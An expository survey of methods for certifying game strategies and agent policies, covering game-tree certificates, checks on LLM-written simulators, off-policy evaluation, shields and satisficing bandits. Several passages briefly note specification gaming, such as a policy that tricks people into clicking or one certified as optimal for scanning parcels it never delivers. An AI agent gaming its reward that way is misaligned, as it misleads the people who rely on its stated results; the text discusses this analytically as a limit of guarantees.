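Some games with hidden information have no small certificate. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Zhang and Sandholm considered a game of T rounds, worth 1/T points each, in which only one player learns what the opponent chose after each round. They proved that a certificate with error ε needs at least on the order of N^(1−cε) nodes, where N is the number of nodes in the game tree and c is a constant. As the permitted error shrinks, this bound approaches the size of the whole tree.

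A checker can't safely leave out any large part of this game's tree, because the player who learns nothing has to be unpredictable. The opponent sees every past choice and will profit from any pattern. Over ten rounds, a strategy within 0.05 points of equilibrium has to be at least as unpredictable as nine tosses of a fair coin, which spreads play over nearly all the possible sequences. A player with something to hide often can't settle on one good answer and ignore the rest, as a chess player can.

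Finding a small certificate can be hard even when one exists. Zhang and Sandholm proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a certificate less than roughly log N times the size of the smallest one. The proof uses a game in which one player secretly picks one of several sets and the opponent tries to name an element outside it. A certificate must include enough sets to cover every element, and finding the smallest such group is a well-known hard problem. With perfect information, a variant of alpha-beta search finds the smallest certificate in linear time, so the difficulty comes from the hidden information. This difficulty probably matters little in practice, because a designer can accept a certificate that is larger than necessary.

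A different obstacle arises when the searcher has to learn the game's rules by exploring it. Suppose the first player enters a 40-bit code, winning if it is right and losing otherwise. The path to the right code is a certificate of about 40 nodes that anybody can check immediately. But there are over a trillion codes, and without a hint the searcher may have to try a large share of them. In the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of tries that grows exponentially with the code's length. This extreme case of the verification-generation gap would arise even if the players hid nothing from each other.

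### What the experiments found

Zhang and Sandholm ran their method on several standard test games, including Leduc poker with 13 ranks of cards and Goofspiel. In Goofspiel, two players bid for prizes worth 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each player must use each bid size exactly once, and the higher bid takes the prize. In the usual version, the players learn who won each prize but not what the other bid. In the open version, one player sees the other's bid before bidding, and all bids are public afterwards.

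| Game | Nodes | Explored for the certificate | Needed after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, six prizes, hidden bids | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, six prizes, open bids | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

All of these certificates were exact, with a total exploitability of zero up to rounding. Hiding the bids made the certificate about twelve times as large, although the tree has the same number of nodes. The trimmed certificate for open bids has 4,438 nodes, about three times the square root of the number of nodes in the whole tree, which is close to what the theory predicts.

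Players in Leduc may raise each other without limit, so the game is infinite. The figure of 3,578,472 nodes includes only those with no more than 12 raises in a row. The method never explored past that point, but it still produced a complete proof for the infinite game by showing that neither player has a reason to go on raising.

The certificates also covered a smaller share of the tree as the games grew. With hidden bids, the share was 27.5% for four prizes, 20.5% for five and 13.3% for six, but the certificates themselves grew from 614 nodes to 266,756. A certificate covering even a billionth of the tree of no-limit Texas hold'em would be impractically large. Libratus, the first AI to defeat top professionals at the two-player version of that game, planned with a simplified model of it, and Zhang and Sandholm note that such simplifications came with no guarantee of low exploitability.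 For games of that size, the evidence that a strategy is good still comes mostly from playing it.

### Certifying a game by playing it

The 2020 method requires a simulator that can jump to any node and, in its main form, the exact probabilities of chance events. Simulators of wars and financial markets often provide neither. In those cases, the user can only play from the beginning and see what happens. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) adapts the method to this situation.

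Since the probabilities are unknown, the new method estimates them from the games played so far and widens the payoff bounds to allow for error. At a chance node with A possible outcomes, it lowers the lower bound and raises the upper bound by

R × √[(A ln 2 + ln(t²Cn)) / 2m]

where R is the range of possible payoffs after that node, t is the number of games played, m is the number of times play has passed through the node, C is the number of chance nodes found so far and n is the number of players. After t games, all the bounds are correct with probability at least 1 − 2/t². The certificate has become a statistical one, like the test on records of bridges.

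In Coin Toss, payoffs range from −$1 to $1 and every game starts with the toss. After 10,000 games, the formula gives a margin of error of about $0.064 in each direction, so the optimistic and pessimistic values are still about $0.13 apart even if the players have explored everything relevant. After a million games, the gap is about $0.015. The error after t games shrinks in proportion to √(log t / t), and Zhang and Sandholm proved that no method with this kind of guarantee can improve on that rate.

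The players again explore optimistically, which is an old idea. With one player and no randomness, the method becomes A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. With one player choosing among slot machines, it is essentially UCB1, a standard rule for deciding which machine to try next.

In tests on Goofspiel with four prizes and on 13-rank Leduc poker, the method proved non-trivial bounds after fewer games than the tree has nodes. To count as non-trivial, a bound only has to be smaller than the game's whole range of payoffs, which is 20 points for Goofspiel and 26 for Leduc. Getting a strategy within a tenth of a point of equilibrium would take many more games.

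### A world model that passes its check and loses

These certificates apply to the game as simulated, so if a language model wrote the simulator, somebody has to check the simulator too. The usual procedure is to give the language model the rules and some sample games, have it write the simulator, and accept the simulator once it predicts every move correctly in a sample of random games. A planner then uses the simulator to search for good moves. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) asked whether a simulator that passes this check is fit for planning.

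The main test used a small relative of chess with an extra rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the side with more pieces wins. This rule decides about half of games between competent players but about 2.5% of games between random players, who tend to blunder before move 100. A program that leaves the rule out will pass the check if the sample contains no game that the rule decides. If the rule decides a share r of random games, the probability that a sample of N games contains none of them is (1 − r)^N, which is about 36% for r = 2.5% and N = 40.

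To measure how much the missing rule hurt play, Aguilar Martín matched a planner that used a program without the rule against one that used the true game. The first planner scored 0.404 points per game, counting a draw as half, compared with 0.495 when both planners used the true game. The faulty program was right about at least 98% of the positions that its planner visited, but its errors were in the positions that decided the result.

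That faulty program was written by hand to isolate the effect of one missing rule. Aguilar Martín also had GPT-5.4-mini write 20 programs from a description that omitted the rule. The nine that passed the check did even worse, with an average score of 0.345. A larger sample would expose the fault, since a set of 200 random games fails to include the rule only 0.6% of the time, but it wouldn't fix the program. Even when the sample contained games that involved the rule, the language models failed to work it out, whereas GPT-5.4-mini coded it correctly on the first attempt when the description included it.

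With hidden information, the program must also represent what each player can see, and it can get this wrong. Aguilar Martín hid the centre square in noughts and crosses from both players. A program written without knowledge of this change predicted every move correctly but gave the right view of the board only 2% of the time. No check on moves alone can detect this error, because the moves are the same whatever the players can see. The error is serious because a certificate depends on which nodes a player can tell apart.

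A separate check on the players' information can fail in the same way as the check on moves. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to demonstrate this. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, and must make eight safe moves in a row to survive. The type determines which moves are safe, so a player's moves reveal it. The survivors then guess each other's type. Players who know the rules always reach this stage, while two random players do so about once in 65,000 games. Aguilar Martín altered a correct program so that it inferred the wrong type only in the final round. In 2,000 random games, the check made 8,156 comparisons and found no errors. The altered program then lost all 1,200 games against an opponent using the correct program.

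The check's result was statistically valid. Passing 2,000 random games shows, with 95% confidence, that random players would meet an error in at most about 0.15% of games. But the planner doesn't play at random, and it met the error every time. Zhang and Sandholm's method is less prone to this problem because it explores where optimistic players would go and assumes the worst about the parts of the game it hasn't explored.

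Beacon is an artificial game designed to make the check fail as badly as possible, and its faulty program was also made by hand. When Aguilar Martín replaced just one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner that used the true rules, the check found four errors and rejected the program. If nobody has the rules in a form a computer can search, records of games between skilled people might work instead, but they would only test the positions that skilled people reach.

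## How can an agent certify a policy when it cannot see the full state?

A single agent has no opponent to exploit its mistakes, but it usually lacks the exact model that made the courier's van policy easy to check. Researchers have developed three main ways to certify its policy anyway, and each certifies something different.

| Method | What it certifies | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical acceptance | A new policy probably earns at least as much reward as the old one | Records of past decisions and their results |
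| Policy certificate | The current policy is probably within ε of the best | A full view of the state |
| Shield | No permitted action can lead to an unsafe state | A list of everything that can happen |

### Accepting a new policy from old records

Suppose the courier has been choosing between the bridge and the road by tossing a fair coin, and wonders whether to take the bridge 90% of the time instead. The courier can use past records to estimate how well this would work without trying it. Importance sampling weights each recorded result by the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. A bridge crossing counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and a road trip 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times.

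In 1,000 days of records, 480 crossings earned 10 points each, 20 crossings lost 50 each, and 500 road trips earned 3 each, so the coin averaged 5.3 points a day. The weighted average, which estimates the value of the new policy, is 7.14, with a 95% lower confidence limit of about 6.3 from a t-test. That limit is above the coin's average, so the courier switches to the new policy. With only 100 days in the same proportions, the estimate would still be 7.14, but the lower limit would be about 4.4 and the courier would keep using the coin.

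When a policy makes many decisions in a row, the weights multiply. After 20 decisions with a weight of 1.8 each, one run counts about 127,000 times. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows this problem in a standard test where a car has to climb out of a valley. Returns were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, but a weighted return could in principle exceed two billion. With 100,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower limit of about −5.8 million. The paper therefore caps the weighted returns. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower limit on the capped average is also valid for the real one. This raised the limit to 0.154, close to the sample average of 0.191.

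They then tested the method on a simulator of online advertising, trained on data from a large company's website. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per run of 20 adverts. With records of two million runs, the lower limit for a new policy was 0.077, which is above the existing policy's value but hardly justifies switching. Three million more runs raised the limit to 0.0803. The new policy's true value was about 0.086. These figures all measure clicks, which are a proxy, so a policy that tricked people into clicking would pass the same test.

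Testing many candidates on the same records creates another problem. If 20 bad policies each have a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, at least one will pass 64% of the time. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) avoids this by splitting the records:

1. Search a fifth of the records for the most promising policy that seems likely to pass.
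2. Compute that policy's lower confidence limit from the other four fifths.
3. Return the policy if the limit reaches the threshold. Otherwise report that no solution was found.

In the tests, which allowed a 5% error rate, the algorithm wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time on the car problem and never on the other two. But the guarantee covers only one round. Over k rounds, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy is at most kδ, where δ is the chance allowed per round. The paper originally gave this bound as 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*. At 5% per round, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing, so an agent that keeps improving itself needs a stricter test each time or a limit on the number of attempts.

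*SNPL* (2025) instead adds random noise when narrowing down many candidate policies, which limits how closely the selection can fit the records. It then adjusts the confidence limits to account for the selection. If no candidate passes, it returns the existing policy.

### Changing only what the records cover

Another approach changes the old policy only where there is enough data. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) starts from an old policy with a small memory, such as the last two observations. Its algorithm treats each combination of memory and current observation as a fully visible state. If the records contain more than N examples of an action in one of these states, the algorithm can change how often the policy takes it. Otherwise, it keeps the old policy's probability for that action.

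With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worth at least the old policy's value minus ζ, where

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) ln(2MA2^Z / δ)] − estimated gain

V is a limit on the size of the total reward, γ is the discount factor, M is the number of memory-observation combinations, A is the number of actions, and Z is the number of observations. The estimated gain is how much better the new policy looks in the model built from the records.

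For a problem the size of the van example, with V = 200, γ = 0.9, M = A = Z = 2 and δ = 5%, setting N to 20 makes the first term about 6,400 points. The van's total reward can't vary by more than 300, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the term to 5 points would take about 33 million examples of each action in each situation. Simão and colleagues got good results in their experiments with N between 5 and 100. Those results are evidence for the method, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

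The cautious algorithm was tested on three small problems, with 500 sets of records for each setting. Ordinary learning from the same records often produced policies worse than the old one, especially when there were few records. The cautious algorithm did much better. In a maze where remembering two observations was almost enough to act well, it reliably beat the old policy, except for a drop in the worst 1% of cases when N was smallest.

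The algorithm was less reliable on a voicemail problem, in which a machine has to work out from noisy answers whether the user wants to keep a message. When the policy could use only the latest answer, the new policy could be substantially worse than the old one. Neither raising N nor adding more data fixed this. The old policy partly made up for its poor memory by acting at random, but once the algorithm had enough records, it replaced that policy with a deterministic one. Giving the policy a longer memory solved the problem.

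Recent work aims to reduce the data these methods need. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known relationships between the probabilities in the model. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) also blocks actions that appear unsafe in the records, which improved both average and worst-case performance, particularly when data were scarce.

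### When the old policy knew more than the records

Importance sampling can still evaluate a policy when the state is hidden. Each weight is a ratio of how likely the new and old policies were to take the recorded actions, because the environment's unknown probabilities cancel out. But the method can fail if whoever made the old decisions could see something that the records omit.

Suppose the river is high on one day in five, and crossing then loses 50 points. An experienced courier looks at the river, crosses when it is low and otherwise takes the road. The records show only the route and the payoff. Crossings make up 80% of the trips and always earn 10, while road trips make up the other 20% and earn 3, so the average is 8.6. A checker that assumes the courier chose at random will estimate the value of always crossing at 10. The true value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. More records don't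 correct the estimate, and they raise the checker's lower limit towards 10.

Statisticians call the river level an unobserved confounder. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) warns that standard methods are biased in such cases and can lead to harmful decisions. Simão and colleagues rule the problem out by assuming that the old policy used only the recorded history. This assumption is reasonable when a program made the decisions and logged its inputs, but much less so when doctors made them, because doctors notice many things they don't write down.

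The most cautious remedy is to assume the worst about every choice that nobody tried. On the 20% of days when the courier took the road, crossing might have lost 50 points. That gives a lower bound of −2 for always crossing, so the checker correctly rejects it. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes that such bounds need no strong assumptions but can be conservative. They will also reject many good policies.

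A less cautious remedy is to assume a limit on how much the hidden fact influenced the old policy. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) does this for sequences of decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the limit as a factor Γ on the odds of choosing an action. An analyst can raise Γ until the new policy no longer passes, and then judge whether a hidden influence that strong is plausible. The records can't show whether it is. In the courier's case no finite Γ would be right, because a high river reduces the odds of crossing to zero.

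Past records also mislead if the world changes. A bridge that was sound for ten years may be wearing out. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate when the environment changes.

### A certificate before every episode

An agent that learns by trial and error can suddenly get worse when it starts exploring something new. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents algorithms that warn of this beforehand. Before each episode, such as treating one patient, the algorithm outputs a range for the policy's expected reward and a limit, ε, on how far the policy falls short of the best one.

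The basic version works like this:

1. For each action in each state, estimate the average reward and the probability of each next state from past episodes.
2. Working back from the last step, compute an optimistic value for each action by adding a margin of error, and a pessimistic one by subtracting it.
3. Choose the action with the highest optimistic value in each state.
4. Report the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic values at the starting state as ε.

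If the optimistic value is 4.1 and the pessimistic value is 3.6, no policy is worth more than 4.1 and the current policy is worth at least 3.6, so the current policy is within 0.5 of the best. The certificates for games with unexplored branches use the same comparison. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certificate the algorithm issues is correct.

An algorithm could satisfy that condition by always reporting the largest possible gap, so Dann and colleagues also proved that large certificates become rare. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most on the order of SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10 states, 40 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.5, that is about a million episodes. A bound on total regret can be just as good, but it doesn't show which episodes went badly. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*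 (2026) suggests that an operator can use certificates to hold back a policy until its certificate falls below a chosen tolerance.

Dann and colleagues simulated a problem with the same numbers of states, actions and steps, in which rewards also depended on ten facts known at the start of each episode. After two million episodes, they changed the mix of cases, as when a regional outage changes who phones a call centre. The policy's true shortfall and the certificates both jumped. Their correlation was 0.94, even though the algorithm had no access to the true shortfall.

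The warning worked because the algorithm could detect from the data that the cases were unfamiliar. If nothing in the data had distinguished callers affected by the outage, the algorithm would have treated them as familiar, and the certificates would have stayed small while the service got worse. The guarantee assumes that the agent observes the state and all the relevant background facts, so it does not apply to a POMDP where the agent treats its observations as states.

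A small ε is also poor protection against specification gaming, because it means only that the policy is close to the best at earning the stated reward. If the courier's employer pays for scans, a policy of scanning every parcel at the depot could be certified with ε = 0, even if no parcels are delivered.

### Blocking every action that might be unsafe

A shield limits which actions an agent may take and lets the agent choose among them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) built shields for agents that cannot see the full state. The shield tracks the set of states the agent might be in, given its past actions and observations. It permits an action only if the agent will still have a way to stay safe whatever it observes next. It can also keep the agent out of states from which it could never reach its goal.

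Suppose the courier must never drive a faulty van. The day after a repair, the van is certainly sound, so the shield permits driving. A day of driving may leave the van faulty, and the warning light misses some faults, so the van could be faulty the next morning even if the light is off. The shield then blocks driving, and the courier has to repair the van every other day. If the van starts out sound, this policy is worth about 29 points, compared with 82 for trusting the light.

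A shield depends only on which events are possible, not on how likely they are, so it would block driving even if faults occurred once in a million trips. Wrong probability estimates therefore can't affect it, but it is often very conservative. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) deals with a more flexible standard, in which the policy must stay safe with at least a given probability. In one example, a robot has to move right three times, with a 90% chance of success each time, to reach a place where it can stay safe forever. It succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, which meets a 70% threshold.

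Carr, Junges and colleagues trained agents in six grid worlds, including a maze with hidden traps and an escape from a faster robot. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and could break the safety rule at most once per episode.

| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
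| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

These are averages over the six worlds. The zeros follow from the theorem, because the shield had a correct model of the simulated world. The low numbers after the shield was gradually phased out are more informative, because they show that the agents had mostly learned to avoid danger themselves.

Shields also helped some agents learn. In the maze, an agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps, while one with a shield reached the exit after about 47. In the escape problem, the shield made little difference to the rewards, mainly because the collisions it prevented were already very unlikely.

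Computing a shield can take a lot of computation because an agent that cannot tell n states apart might have to consider up to 2^n − 1 sets of them. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the problem into parts, computes a shield for each and permits only actions that every relevant shield allows. In a pursuit problem with 49,235 states, this method took about 77 minutes, while the standard method ran for more than a day without finishing. The paper describes the improvement as two orders of magnitude, but the problem sizes it lists suggest something closer to a factor of five.

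Every shield depends on its list of possible events. For a rule about avoiding danger, the list can include events that never happen, but it must include every event that does. If the garage sometimes fits a defective part and the model omits failed repairs, the shield will let the courier drive a faulty van. The shield also doesn't stop the agent from gaming its reward in ways the safety rule allows, such as scanning parcels at the depot.

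### Can guarantees reach open-ended settings?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending guarantees of this kind to advanced AI. Their approach combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI system against the specification in that model. They argue that AI systems posing risks comparable to those of critical infrastructure should meet safety standards at least as strict as the high ones infrastructure already has to meet. Developers would have to show that systems above some level of risk or capability meet these standards. Dalrymple and colleagues think research could plausibly make such guarantees feasible without making the systems uncompetitive.

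The results on shields give some support to this view. A world model has to include every outcome that could happen, but it doesn't have to predict which one will.

Sceptics reply that there are harder problems than writing the proof. A verifier needs an exact specification, and nobody has one for "causes no serious harm". A proof about a model also doesn't show that the model fits the world, and no further proof can. To be safe, a developer can include more possible faults in the model. But as the van example shows, if the model includes every fault that nobody can rule out, the verifier will reject most useful actions.

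The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can write a model that includes every relevant danger and still permits enough useful actions. This looks achievable for an insulin pump, because it does only one thing and doctors know the main ways it can cause harm. For an assistant that can write to anyone and run any program, the sceptics seem to be right, at least for now. Its actions affect people whose responses nobody can list, and the largest problem in the shield experiments had only about 50,000 states.

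Developers of such assistants can still prove narrower properties, for example that a program cannot write outside its own directory. For properties they cannot prove, they can make a safety case, the subject of *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it can draw on tests and expert judgment as well as proofs. It can therefore cover harms that nobody has formalized, but a reader has to judge whether the argument is sound, whereas a computer could check a proof.

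## What does learning to meet a threshold cost, and what does it save?

An agent that starts without records or a model has to learn by acting, so bad choices reduce its reward while it learns. The simplest version of this situation is the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In each round, the agent chooses one of several options and receives a random reward. The average reward of each option is hidden, and the agent learns about an option only by choosing it.

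Suppose the courier can take three routes, on which 90%, 70% and 40% of deliveries arrive on time. Each on-time delivery earns one point. The courier doesn't know these rates and would be content with any route on which at least 60% of deliveries arrive on time.

### Two ways to count the loss

Let μ(a) be the average reward of option a, μ\* the highest average, a_t the option chosen in round t, and τ the threshold. Over T rounds,

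Regret = T × μ\* − Σ μ(a_t)

Satisficing regret = Σ max{τ − μ(a_t), 0}

If the courier takes the 70% route for 10,000 deliveries, the regret is 10,000 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 2,000, but the satisficing regret is zero. Each trip on the 40% route adds 0.5 to the regret and 0.2 to the satisficing regret. Later trips on the 90% route don't reduce the satisficing regret, because a trip on any route above the threshold adds zero.

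In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) introduced a version of this measure in which the agent can also stop counting losses once it is confident enough that an option meets the threshold. For cases where a good average isn't enough, they also defined a stricter goal that requires each reward to reach a set level with a set probability.

Ordinary regret has to keep growing. Lai and Robbins proved that a learner that does well on every bandit problem must, over T choices, try each inferior option at least about ln(T)/D times, where D measures how clearly that option's results differ from those of the best one. D is about 0.15 for the 70% route and 0.75 for the 40% route. Over 10,000 deliveries, the courier therefore has to take the 70% route at least about 60 times and the 40% route at least about 12 times, for a regret of about 18. Over a million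 deliveries, the regret rises to about 27.

These trials never end because the 90% route may only seem best after a run of bad luck on another one. A courier who stops checking has a small chance of being stuck with an inferior route forever, and the expected loss from that grows in proportion to T. Still, a regret of 18 is far lower than 2,000, so settling for the 70% route performs much worse by the ordinary measure.

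### How satisficing regret can stay bounded

*Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2023) analyses a simple rule. The learner tries every option once. After that, the learner chooses the option with the highest average so far if that average is at or above the threshold, and otherwise chooses an option at random.

Under this rule, the courier takes the 40% route for only three reasons:

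- **To try it once.** This accounts for one trip.
- **Because it looks good enough by luck.** By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its record is 60% or better after n trips is at most e^(−0.08n). Summed over every n, this comes to about 12 trips.
- **Because no route looks good enough and the random choice falls on it.** This can happen only while the 90% route has a record below 60%, which has a probability of at most e^(−0.18n) after n trips on that route. A random choice is as likely to fall on the 90% route as on the 40% one, so this adds about 5 trips.

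The expected total is at most about 18 trips. Each adds 0.2 points of satisficing regret, so the expected regret is at most about 3.6 however long the courier works. The sums stay finite because the threshold is fixed. Each route's record eventually stays on one side of it, and the courier doesn't need to know which of the good routes is better.

The general bound of Michel and colleagues, which covers other kinds of reward too, is

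Satisficing regret ≤ Σ (Δ_i + 2/Δ_i + 2Δ_i/Δ\*²)

The sum is over the options that miss the threshold. Δ_i is how far option i falls below the threshold, and Δ\* is how far the best option exceeds it.

With three routes, bounded regret saves little over logarithmic regret, because a logarithm grows so slowly. A courier looking for the best route has to take the 40% one about 12 times in the first 10,000 deliveries, for a satisficing regret of about 2.5, and about 18 times in the first million, for a regret of about 3.7. The difference matters much more when there are many options to search.

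The courier can't safely test a route for a while and then commit to it. After 100 trips, the 40% route still has up to a 0.03% chance of looking good enough. A courier who then stopped checking could expect to lose up to about 670 points over ten million deliveries, and the loss would keep growing. The simple rule avoids this because it keeps checking the chosen route after every trip.

### A lower bound that didn't apply

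Reverdy and colleagues argued that if the agent requires certainty, its satisficing regret must also grow logarithmically and so cannot be bounded. This claim remained in the literature for several years. They took the bound from a problem in which the agent chooses k options each round and has to find the k best. In that problem, the courier would have to find both good routes, but satisficing requires only one.

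*Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) noted that its bounded result conflicted with this claim, and Michel and colleagues later explained the error. The original authors' *Correction to "Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems"* (2021) repairs the proof of a different theorem.

*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) also showed that a satisficing agent can settle permanently on a good option. The agent chooses the option with the highest value of n × (average reward − aspiration level), where n is the number of times it has tried that option. When an option is above the aspiration level, each further trial tends to raise this value, so the agent stays with it. When every option is below, the agent tends to move to those it has tried least.

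### Searching a large set of options

The bounds above become useless if some options miss the threshold by very little. Suppose the courier is choosing among infinitely many departure times instead of routes, and some are too late by only a second. Earlier methods need on the order of 1/δ² trials to rule out an option that misses by δ, and they lose about 1/δ points in the process. For δ = 0.001, that is a million trials and 1,000 points to reject one departure time.

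Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, avoid this with a method called SELECT. It works in rounds:

1. Run an ordinary learning routine for a while, then pick at random one of the choices it made. Because the routine's average regret shrinks over time, a random pick from a long run is close to the best option on average.
2. Try the chosen option a fixed number of times.
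3. Keep using it as long as its lower confidence limit, average − √(4 ln(n)/n), is at or above the threshold, where n is the number of trials in this round. When the limit falls below the threshold, start a longer round.

Step 3 applies the rule L(a) ≥ τ again after every trial. When the number of options is finite, steps 1 and 2 each take 4^i trials in round i. The 90% route needs about 245 trials before its lower limit reaches 60%, so it has a fair chance of passing in round 4, which has 256 forced trials. The 70% route needs about 3,200 trials and will usually fail until round 6.

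SELECT therefore rejects many good options early. Earlier methods kept doubtful options by judging them on the plain average or an upper confidence limit. SELECT rejects doubtful options, so one below the threshold survives step 3 for only about one extra trial on average, however small its shortfall. Rejecting the 70% route by mistake only sends the courier back to searching.

With K options and a gap of Δ\* between the best option and the threshold, the expected satisficing regret of SELECT is at most on the order of K/Δ\*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Feng and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound: for any algorithm and any small Δ\*, there is a problem on which the algorithm's regret is at least on the order of K/Δ\*. No other gap appears in these bounds, so they no longer grow when some options barely miss the threshold.

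The threshold therefore affects the bound on the loss from learning. In the courier's case, K/Δ\* is 3/0.3 = 10 for a threshold of 60%, but 60 for a threshold of 85% and 300 for 89%. The bound rises faster when each option combines d settings, such as a time, a speed and a load. If similar settings give similar results, it grows as 1/Δ\*^(d+1), so with five settings, halving Δ\* multiplies it by 64.

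SELECT may force many trials of a bad option. If round 4 proposes the 40% route, the 256 forced trials lose 51 points. Feng and colleagues therefore give a variant, for finite sets of options, that stops the forced trials early if the option's upper confidence limit is below the threshold. Its bound is the smaller of K/Δ\* and K/Δ, where Δ is the distance from the threshold to the best option that misses it.

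A test of this variant used four options with averages of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and a threshold of 0.7. Averaged over 5,000 runs, satisficing regret barely rose after 2,500 rounds for either this variant or SAT-UCB, a method by Michel and colleagues. It kept rising for Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. When the options formed a continuous range, SELECT's satisficing regret levelled off after about 500 rounds, but SAT-UCB's did not.

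In another line of work, Russo and Van Roy set the threshold relative to the best option, counting any option within ε of it as good enough. Their agent has to know ε but not the best average. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) explains why this helps when there are many options. The agent aims for the first option within ε of the best, and its regret bound depends on how common such options are, not on the total number of options. If one option in ten is good enough, the bound is the same for a hundred options as for a million. The bound also includes a term of εT, because the agent can lose up to ε in each of T rounds by settling.

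### When no option is good enough

If the courier demands a route that is on time 95% of the time, satisficing regret grows by at least 0.05 with every delivery. The simple rule of Michel and colleagues then does badly because, once every route's recorded on-time rate is below 95%, it has the courier choose at random forever.

SAT-UCB handles this case by adding an upper confidence limit for each option. If an option's average meets the threshold, the agent chooses it. If no average does but some upper limits are above the threshold, the agent picks at random among those options. If every upper limit is below the threshold, the agent uses the standard rule UCB1, which chooses the option with the highest limit. Its ordinary regret then grows only logarithmically.

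SELECT needs no separate rule for when the threshold is out of reach. Each failed check leads to a longer run of the ordinary learning routine, and the total regret is about the same as if the agent had used that routine all along. In both methods, the fallback is to keep looking for the best option. This works well for choosing routes, but an agent that maximizes whenever it can't meet its threshold loses whatever safety the threshold was meant to provide.

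*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) extends the approach of SELECT to problems where each choice also uses up a limited budget. Rates that change over time are harder to handle. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) shows that the simple rule still has bounded satisficing regret under certain conditions, including that one option always meets the threshold. A courier may not have such an option if a good route gets worse while a bad one improves.

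### Rare large losses

A low average loss can hide a small chance of a very large one. Feng and colleagues proved that on some problems with two options, SELECT's satisficing regret over T rounds is at least T/14 with a probability of at least ¼ × e^(−2(ln T)²), which means its losses are heavy-tailed. For 10,000 rounds, this lower bound on the probability is less than 10⁻⁷⁴, so the theorem by itself gives little reason to worry, though the true probability may be much higher.

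They also designed SELECT-LITE, a version with lighter tails. Its rounds grow more slowly, so the agent never has to risk one enormous round, and it uses wider confidence limits. For large x, the probability of losing more than x points falls at least as fast as e^(−c·x^ζ), however long the agent runs. Here c is a constant, and the designer chooses ζ between 0 and 1.

The extra protection against large losses raises the average loss, but it stays bounded. With a finite number of options, the bound grows as 1/Δ\* for SELECT, as about 1/Δ\*^1.4 for SELECT-LITE with ζ = 0.1, and as about 1/Δ\*^3.9 with ζ = 0.4. The increase is much larger for ordinary regret, because any method with light tails has an expected regret that grows as a power of T instead of logarithmically. In simulations, SELECT-LITE had fewer large losses than SELECT. Its tail was thinner with ζ = 0.1 than with ζ = 0.4 because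 the agent needed fewer rounds to find a good option, even though in theory the tail declines faster with ζ = 0.4.

### More than one state

In a bandit problem, a choice doesn't affect later options. *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs* (Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2025) extends the bandit results to Markov decision processes, where actions also change the state of the world. The agent sees the state but doesn't know the rewards or how actions change the state. It wants a policy whose long-run average reward is above the threshold.

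The algorithm first samples every action in every state, builds a model from the results, and finds the best policy in that model. If the policy meets the threshold in the model, the agent follows it until it has visited all the states the policy keeps returning to, then updates the model and checks again. If the policy falls short, the agent gathers more samples. When some policy exceeds the threshold, the expected satisficing regret is at most a constant that depends on the numbers of states and actions, the gaps around the threshold, and how long it takes to get from one state to another.

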